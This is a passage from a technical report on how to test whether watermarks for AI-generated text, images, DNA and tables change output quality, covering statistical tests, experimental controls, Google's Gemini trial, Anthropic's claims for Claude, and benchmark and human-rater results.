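where the sum runs over all tokens y. With two equally likely tokens, of which only the first has a bit of 1, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Another key may favour the second token, so the average over keys is still 0.5 each. Under a fixed key, however, the model samples from a reweighted distribution, p_k.

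Provatas and colleagues took 256 model states, each partway through a sequence, and drew 5,000 tokens from p and another 5,000 from p_k at each one. They compared the counts with the distribution that the draws came from, using the statistic

G = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

where O is the observed count of a token and E the expected count. Textbook cut-offs for G assume reasonably large expected counts, and here the average was only 1.2. They therefore simulated 999 sets of draws from the correct distribution and checked how many had a G at least as large. This works like a permutation test, with simulation in place of shuffling.

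At the 0.05 level, 256 tests of a correct sampler should produce about 12.8 rejections by chance.

| Draws | Compared with | Carbon | GENERator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked sampler (p_k) | p_k | 13 of 256 | 5 of 256 |
| Ordinary sampler (p) | p | 12 of 256 | 14 of 256 |
| Control: ordinary sampler (p) | p_k | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Five rejections is fewer than expected, with a probability of about 1 percent, but a faulty sampler would produce too many.

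The first row compares the watermarked sampler with its own target, so it shows that the software draws correctly from the reweighted distribution. It doesn't show that the watermark leaves the output unchanged. Provatas and colleagues relied on separate tests of the code to check that the software computed the reweighted distribution correctly. Only the last row compares clean output with the fixed-key distribution, and the test found a difference at all 16 states. They included this comparison as a control, to show that the test could tell the two apart, but it is the main result for a developer interested in fidelity.

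The control also doesn't show how small an error the test would catch. As a rough guide, suppose all 4,096 tokens are equally likely, and a fault raises half the probabilities by some percentage and lowers the rest by the same amount. At a single state, that percentage would have to be about 21 for a standard chi-squared test with 5,000 draws to have 80 percent power. Testing all 256 states together is much more sensitive. A 10 percent fault at every state would give about 36 rejections instead of 12.8.

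A developer who knows the probability of each token without the watermark, p(x), and with it, p_k(x), can measure the watermark's effect without sampling. Half the sum of |p(x) − p_k(x)| over all tokens is the exact total variation distance at that state, so no p-value is needed. Nobody can compute this distance for a finished image, but in a seed-based watermark the clean seed has a known distribution, so the developer can test whether the watermarked seeds follow it.

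### One variable at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) test compares the distributions of a single numerical variable in two samples. The K–S distance D is the largest difference, over all values x, between the proportions of the two samples that are at or below x. For two independent samples of n values each, D is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n).

The K–S test can be very sensitive when applied to seeds. PP-Mark's marked values have the same mean and variance as Gaussian noise, but their K–S distance from it is about 0.20. With 1,000 marked values from a single seed, the cut-off for detecting a difference from a known distribution is about 0.04.

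Under Gaussian Shading with a fixed key and nonce, about half of a seed's values are positive and half negative, so pooling all the positions gives an ordinary Gaussian. The developer has to test one position across many seeds instead, because its sign never changes.

Tabular data illustrate how K–S distances depend on sample size. Cui and Bi (2026), in *Observation-Level Watermarking and Detection for Tabular Data*, convert each value in a column to its position between 0 and 1 in the column's distribution, add secret noise, and convert it back in a way that should preserve the distribution. The table shows the average K–S distances they measured between original and watermarked columns of simulated normal and Poisson (count) data. Its last two columns give calculated values for two independent samples of a continuous variable from the same distribution.

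| Rows | Normal data | Poisson data | Average distance by chance | 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.086 |
| 2,000 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.043 |
| 5,000 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.017 | 0.027 |

Cui and Bi write that the distance shrinks as the sample grows, which fits their theorem that the watermark preserves the distribution in the limit. This holds for seven of the eight distributions they tried, but for Poisson data the distance stays at 0.049, which suggests a real change. A distance of that size looks like noise with 500 rows but is far above the cut-off with 5,000.

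The distances in the normal column are about a third smaller than two independent samples would give, because each watermarked value stays close to its original, with a correlation of about 0.96. The standard cut-off assumes independence, so it is too lenient here. A better test would repeatedly swap randomly chosen values with their own watermarked copies and recompute the distance.

Large samples create the opposite problem, since even trivial differences become significant. In *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, Ceppi and Sanchez (2026) compared the detection scores that two text watermarks gave to unwatermarked text. With 4,000 scores each, a gap of 0.042 had a p-value of 0.002, and they reasonably treated it as negligible for their purpose. In *Beyond Marginals* (2026), a framework for evaluating synthetic databases, the cut-off for the difference never falls below 0.05. This floor works as a tolerance,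 much like the margin in an equivalence test, but it needs its own justification. With 5,000 rows, Cui and Bi's Poisson data would pass about half the time.

K–S tests also don't measure relationships between variables. If a watermark shuffled each column of a table independently, every K–S distance would be zero, even though the rows would no longer make sense. Cui and Bi therefore dropped the K–S distance for data with several variables and checked whether a regression still recovered the right coefficients.

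### Designing a test for a watermark

The clean and watermarked sets should use the same prompts, with the same number of images per prompt, as in an FID comparison. A classifier also needs separate prompts for training and testing, so that it can't benefit from memorising pictures of the same subject.

If the company will reuse a key across images, the test has to do the same, because any distortion-free watermark would pass a test that used a fresh key for every image.

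The shuffling should keep dependent images together. If the software draws one nonce for each request and makes ten images from it, those images share their signs and resemble each other, even if each is individually indistinguishable from clean output. A test that shuffles single images treats the ten as independent and can find a difference in the distribution of single images when none exists. Tossing a coin for each prompt and, on heads, swapping its whole clean group with its whole watermarked group avoids this problem.

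If each user has a separate key and the claim is about users on average, the permutation test should keep each key's images together and shuffle these groups with clean groups of the same size. With only three watermarked and three clean groups, the test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level. The groups can be relabelled in only 20 ways, and a symmetric distance such as MMD gives the same value when the two labels are swapped, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With five groups on each side, it is 2/252, or about 0.008.

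Every test should include two controls. The first compares clean output with more clean output, and the test should reject about 5 percent of the time. A higher rate suggests a fault in the procedure, such as a software update between the two runs. The second control uses output known to differ. Gunn and colleagues' perfect scores on the other watermarks served as this control and showed that the network and its training worked. But those watermarks were easy to detect, so the scores are weak evidence that the network could detect faint ones.

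A developer can make a harder control by diluting an easy one, for example by replacing 5 percent of a clean set with Gaussian Shading images made under a fixed key. The total variation distance from clean output is then at most 0.05, so the best possible accuracy is at most 52.5 percent. With 3,000 held-out images, a network that recognises Gaussian Shading perfectly would detect this mixture about 86 percent of the time. If only 1 percent of the set were replaced, it would detect the mixture about 14 percent of the time.

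Repeating the whole test on sets with different proportions of altered images gives a power curve to publish beside the result. The curve shows the smallest proportion the test can detect when the network can learn the alteration. The test would miss a watermark like PRC at any proportion, because the network can't learn its pattern.

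## Evidence from users, human raters and task scores

FID and two-sample tests compare statistics that a researcher has chosen. A company can instead ask people how good the output is, or check whether the model still solves problems correctly. These measures are closer to what users care about and don't depend on Inception features. However, they are poor at detecting small shifts in the output distribution, because many different answers can satisfy a user or count as correct. Most of the evidence from these measures concerns text.

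### Google's live trial in Gemini

The largest trial tested SynthID-Text, the tournament watermark that Provatas and colleagues later used for DNA. Google DeepMind ran the trial on Gemini users, and Dathathri and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2024. According to Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content*, the system randomly sent users' prompts to either the regular model or a watermarked one, for a total of 20 million interactions. Users could rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the ratings showed no statistically significant loss of quality (*Watermarking*, 2026).

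Each prompt was randomly assigned to a model, so the users and questions in the two groups should have been similar. A comparison of ratings before and after a launch would also reflect other changes in the model or its users.

A trial of this size can detect tiny changes in the average rating. How tiny depends on how often users give ratings and how the traffic was split. Suppose each model gave 10 million responses and users gave a thumbs-up to 1 percent of them. For 80 percent power at the 0.05 level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or

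2.8 × √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000,000) ≈ 0.00012

At a thumbs-up rate of 1 percent, the trial would probably have detected a fall of 0.012 percentage points, to 0.988 percent. If users gave a thumbs-up to only 0.1 percent of responses, the smallest detectable change would be 0.004 percentage points, or about 4 percent of all thumbs-up.

An average over all traffic can still hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 5 percent of prompts are about programming, and the watermark cuts the thumbs-up rate on those from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. The overall rate then falls by 0.01 percentage points, and the trial would miss the change about four times in ten.

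A thumbs-up also applies to a single response, so it can't show that other users received nearly the same one. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note in *Watermarks Without Verification* that with a fixed key, repeated responses to one prompt become more alike, which a user who asks each question only once can't notice.

Nemecek and colleagues also point out that Google ran the trial itself, reported it only in aggregate, and used the distortion-free setting, for which equal quality follows from the design. Because the tournament's random choices change with the preceding tokens, an average over millions of varied responses behaves much like an average over keys, which is what the proof covers. The trial is good evidence that the software worked at scale, but not that quality is preserved in SynthID-Text's other setting, which distorts the distribution to give a stronger signal.

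Users may not notice a change that a statistical test easily detects. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes tests that look for a watermark by querying a model, without the watermark key. It reports a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs for one of these tests, applied to SynthID-Text on Gemma-7B, an open Google model.

### Anthropic's evidence for Claude

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the company is extending watermarks to older models.

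Anthropic says its internal testing found that watermarking had no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gives no figures and doesn't describe the tests. The rest of its evidence comes from two Google studies, the Gemini trial and a controlled study in which people saw no difference in quality between watermarked and unwatermarked answers shown side by side. Both studies tested another company's model, possibly with different watermark settings.

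Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison on Claude because users can't switch the watermark off, so Nemecek and colleagues want Anthropic to release matched outputs with and without it. For some older models, the watermark may be missing if a developer changes sampling settings such as the temperature, but those settings also change the text.

Many users worried that the watermark would damage code. Anthropic replies that the watermark has nothing to act on where only one token is right. This holds when the model is nearly certain, but a model often gives a wrong token some chance. Suppose it gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. In one layer of the tournament, if the key favours only the wrong token, its probability becomes

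0.1 × (1 + 1 − 0.1) = 0.19

If the key favours only the right token, the wrong token's probability falls to 0.01, and if the key treats both alike, it stays at 0.1. The average over these equally likely cases is still 0.1. A distortion-free watermark therefore doesn't make this mistake more common on average, but a fixed key makes it more likely in some contexts and less likely in others.

### Watermarked language models on benchmarks

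Yossef and colleagues argue that a distortion-free guarantee spares developers from retesting a model on every benchmark. This is right on average over keys for questions scored one at a time, provided the software meets the guarantee. Developers can use a benchmark to check the software and to measure how the model scores under a particular key.

Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text in its distortion-free setting on two open models. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated a watermarked answer, a clean answer from the same sampling seed, and a second clean answer from a different seed. Comparing the two clean answers shows how much ordinary runs differ, like the clean-versus-clean baseline for FID. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten samples per problem. Before the experiment, they decided how small a difference would count as equivalence.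 Another language model judged which answers were better, seeing each pair in both orders.

| Measure | Margin | Gemma-2-9B (95% interval) | Llama-3.1-8B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity | ±5% | −0.3% (−2.2 to +1.6) | −0.3% (−2.7 to +2.3) |
| Watermarked answer's win rate | 45% to 55% | 50.1% (48.4 to 51.8) | 51.5% (49.0 to 54.0) |
| Change in programs passing their tests | ±5 points | +0.4 (−1.4 to +2.1) | −3.1 (below zero, to just past −5) |

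The prose results on both models and the code result on Gemma fall within the equivalence margins. On Llama, the share of correct programs fell from 63.8 to 60.7 percent with the watermark. The interval for this drop excludes zero, so the loss is statistically significant. It also extends just past the five-point margin, so the watermark failed the equivalence test for code on Llama. Changing only the seed had no comparable effect.

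A loss of three points is unexpected for a distortion-free watermark. It could be due to chance or to the particular key used. Programs reuse many short sequences of tokens, so if a key happens to favour a bad choice after a common sequence, the same mistake can appear in many programs. Repeating the test with several keys would help distinguish these explanations.

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) repeated part of their evaluation with several keys. Their watermark, developed at Meta, replaces the random numbers used to select each token with numbers computed from a secret key and the three preceding tokens. It alternates randomly between two keys so that the same prompt can produce different answers. They compared watermarked and clean output from Qwen 3.5-27B on 12 benchmarks at two temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model's choices more random and the watermark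 stronger. At a temperature of 0.6, average accuracy was 70.6 percent both with and without the watermark. At 1.0, it was 69.1 percent with the watermark and 69.3 percent without it.

Accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell by 3.7 points at both temperatures, a drop not visible in the averages. The programs that failed only with the watermark all used a Python feature without importing it. A fixed key could cause this kind of repeated mistake.

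Sander and colleagues then ran HumanEval with five seeds for the clean model and five keys for the watermarked one. Accuracy averaged 97.1 percent without the watermark and 97.6 percent with it, so the watermark no longer lowered the average. But the standard deviation was 0.9 points across seeds and 2.4 across keys. Five runs are too few to measure the spread precisely, but the difference suggests that some keys do worse than others, so a company that uses one key for years should test that key.

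The spread fell to 0.7 points when the software stopped watermarking tokens whose three preceding tokens had already occurred in the response. Without this rule, a repeated context produces the same random numbers again, which can make a model repeat itself. The guarantee for each token then doesn't extend to the whole response.

### Benchmarks that show damage

Other watermarks do cause clear losses. *DenMark* (2026) reports results for LLaDA1.5-8B, a language model that generates text by diffusion. MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, ARC-Challenge covers school science, and GSM8K contains math word problems. The table's first row gives the clean model's percentage of correct answers, and the other rows give the change in percentage points with each watermark.

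| Watermark | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (percent correct) | 64.0 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 57.6 | 70.6 |
| DenMark | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −5.8 | −1.6 |
| DGMark | −6.0 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −5.3 | −3.9 |
| PatternMark | −8.3 | −2.7 | −4.0 | −6.2 | −5.3 |
| DLM-KGW | −11.3 | −3.9 | −10.7 | −4.4 | −7.6 |

DenMark loses only 1.6 points on average across four benchmarks, and almost all of that comes from a 5.8-point loss on GSM8K. Tests on only the other three would have shown practically no damage.

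A watermark may harm long solutions more than short answers, because one error can spoil a whole solution. If a watermark introduced a fatal error at one token in a thousand, a one-token answer would fail 0.1 percent of the time, but a 100-token solution would fail about 9.5 percent of the time. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that its watermark for open-source models had no statistically detectable effect on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and BoolQ. All three benchmarks ask the model to choose an answer instead of working through a calculation, so they may miss this kind of harm.

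The size of the loss also depends on the model. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the proposed watermark reduced accuracy slightly on average, but with the baseline method, accuracy collapsed on three benchmarks for one of the two models tested. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) reports scores of 71.34 percent with its own watermark and 71.52 percent without a watermark, but often noticeable losses with other methods.

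*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) tested watermarks on medical questions and found that they degraded the model's written reasoning, even though accuracy mostly stayed within the unwatermarked model's 95 percent confidence interval. A doctor would read that reasoning before deciding whether to trust the answer. Perplexity rose with watermark strength but did not track the losses in accuracy or reasoning, so it couldn't have replaced measuring either one directly.

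### Fourteen measures of DNA quality

Nobody can rate a DNA sequence by reading it, so Provatas and colleagues compared watermarked and ordinary output on 14 computed measures. These included the likelihood that the model assigned to its own output, perplexity, the proportions of certain bases, the variety of short sequences, and the length of runs of a single base. They used 256 prompts, with two watermarked and two ordinary continuations for each.

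Provatas and colleagues tested 14 measures at once, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the significant results. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/14, and counts the first k results as significant.

No difference was significant after correction. The smallest adjusted p-value was 0.85 for Carbon and 0.73 for GENERator. All the uncorrected intervals also contained zero, so the correction didn't hide any damage.

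For Carbon, the watermark changed the average negative log-likelihood per token by +0.009, with a 95 percent interval from −0.044 to +0.060. Perplexity is the exponential of this quantity, so the data are consistent with a rise in perplexity of up to about 6 percent. The largest estimated effect on any measure was 0.11 standard deviations, for the average length of single-base runs in GENERator.

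These 14 measures also overlap, so they cover less than 14 independent measures would, and none of them shows whether the DNA would work in a cell. The same study's direct test distinguished the fixed-key token distribution from the clean one at every control state, but none of the 14 measures detected the difference.

### Blinded comparisons of text

Sander and colleagues asked people to compare 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, without knowing which answer had the watermark. The answers came from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. The watermarked answer won 643 times, the unwatermarked one won 620 times, and 4,737 pairs were ties.

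They also ran an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points. The watermarked answers led by 0.4 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.6 to +1.4, so the test passed easily. It also passed for each language except Arabic, where the interval reached +5.2 points in favour of the watermark.

The five-point margin was generous because only 21 percent of pairs had a winner. A gap that large would mean that one version won 13 percent of all pairs and the other 8 percent. The actual interval is much narrower, so the evidence is stronger than the margin required. But the ties include 706 pairs on which the three raters all disagreed with one another and 1,157 in which the majority found both answers equally bad, so a tie doesn't always mean that raters saw no difference.

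The watermarked model also produced about 16 percent more reasoning tokens before its answers, averaging 240 against 207. Sander and colleagues think this is probably random variation, but the average was higher in all five languages. Repetitive loops in a few responses could also explain the increase. If the increase is real, the watermark makes answers slower and more expensive to generate, and people comparing only the finished answers would not notice this.

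### Blinded comparisons of images

Gowal and colleagues use human judgement as their main measure of image quality. During development, team members tried to pick the watermarked image when shown it beside the original. The team aimed for an accuracy within ten points of 50 percent. The test is hard to pass because team members knew what earlier versions of the watermark looked like and could zoom in.

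Gowal and colleagues gave outside raters a more realistic test, in which each rater saw either the original or the watermarked version of an image and looked for visible faults. The study used 1,000 generated images in 25 categories and collected 10,000 ratings for each watermark, half of them on original images. It excluded raters who missed too many obvious faults in ten control images. SynthID-O, a version of Google's watermark for outside partners, had the smallest increase in reported faults, and StegaStamp had the largest.

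Automated scores did not predict these ratings well. TrustMark-Q and VideoSeal-0.0, two other post-hoc watermarks, scored well on automated measures, but people rated them poorly, partly because such measures can miss small but obvious marks. The choice of images also matters. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) found that Stable Signature had learned to put its signal in textured areas, where people are less likely to notice it. Logos and smooth gradients have few such areas, so Gowal and colleagues deliberately included such difficult images.

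In *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026), ten people each tried to identify the watermarked images in a set of 200, half of them watermarked. They were right 49.83 percent of the time. If the 2,000 answers are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 47.6 to 52.0 percent, so these participants had little or no ability to see the watermark.

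The same participants gave watermarked images an average quality score of 3.33 out of 5, against 3.15 for clean ones. The scores come without a margin of error, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the watermark changed the images in a way that people liked, even though they couldn't recognise it as a watermark. A higher rating therefore doesn't prove fidelity, and neither does an improved FID.

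Gaussian Shading with a fixed key makes images generated from the same prompt less varied, and raters who see one picture at a time can't detect this either. In a better test, raters would see several watermarked images for one prompt beside several clean ones and say which group is more varied.
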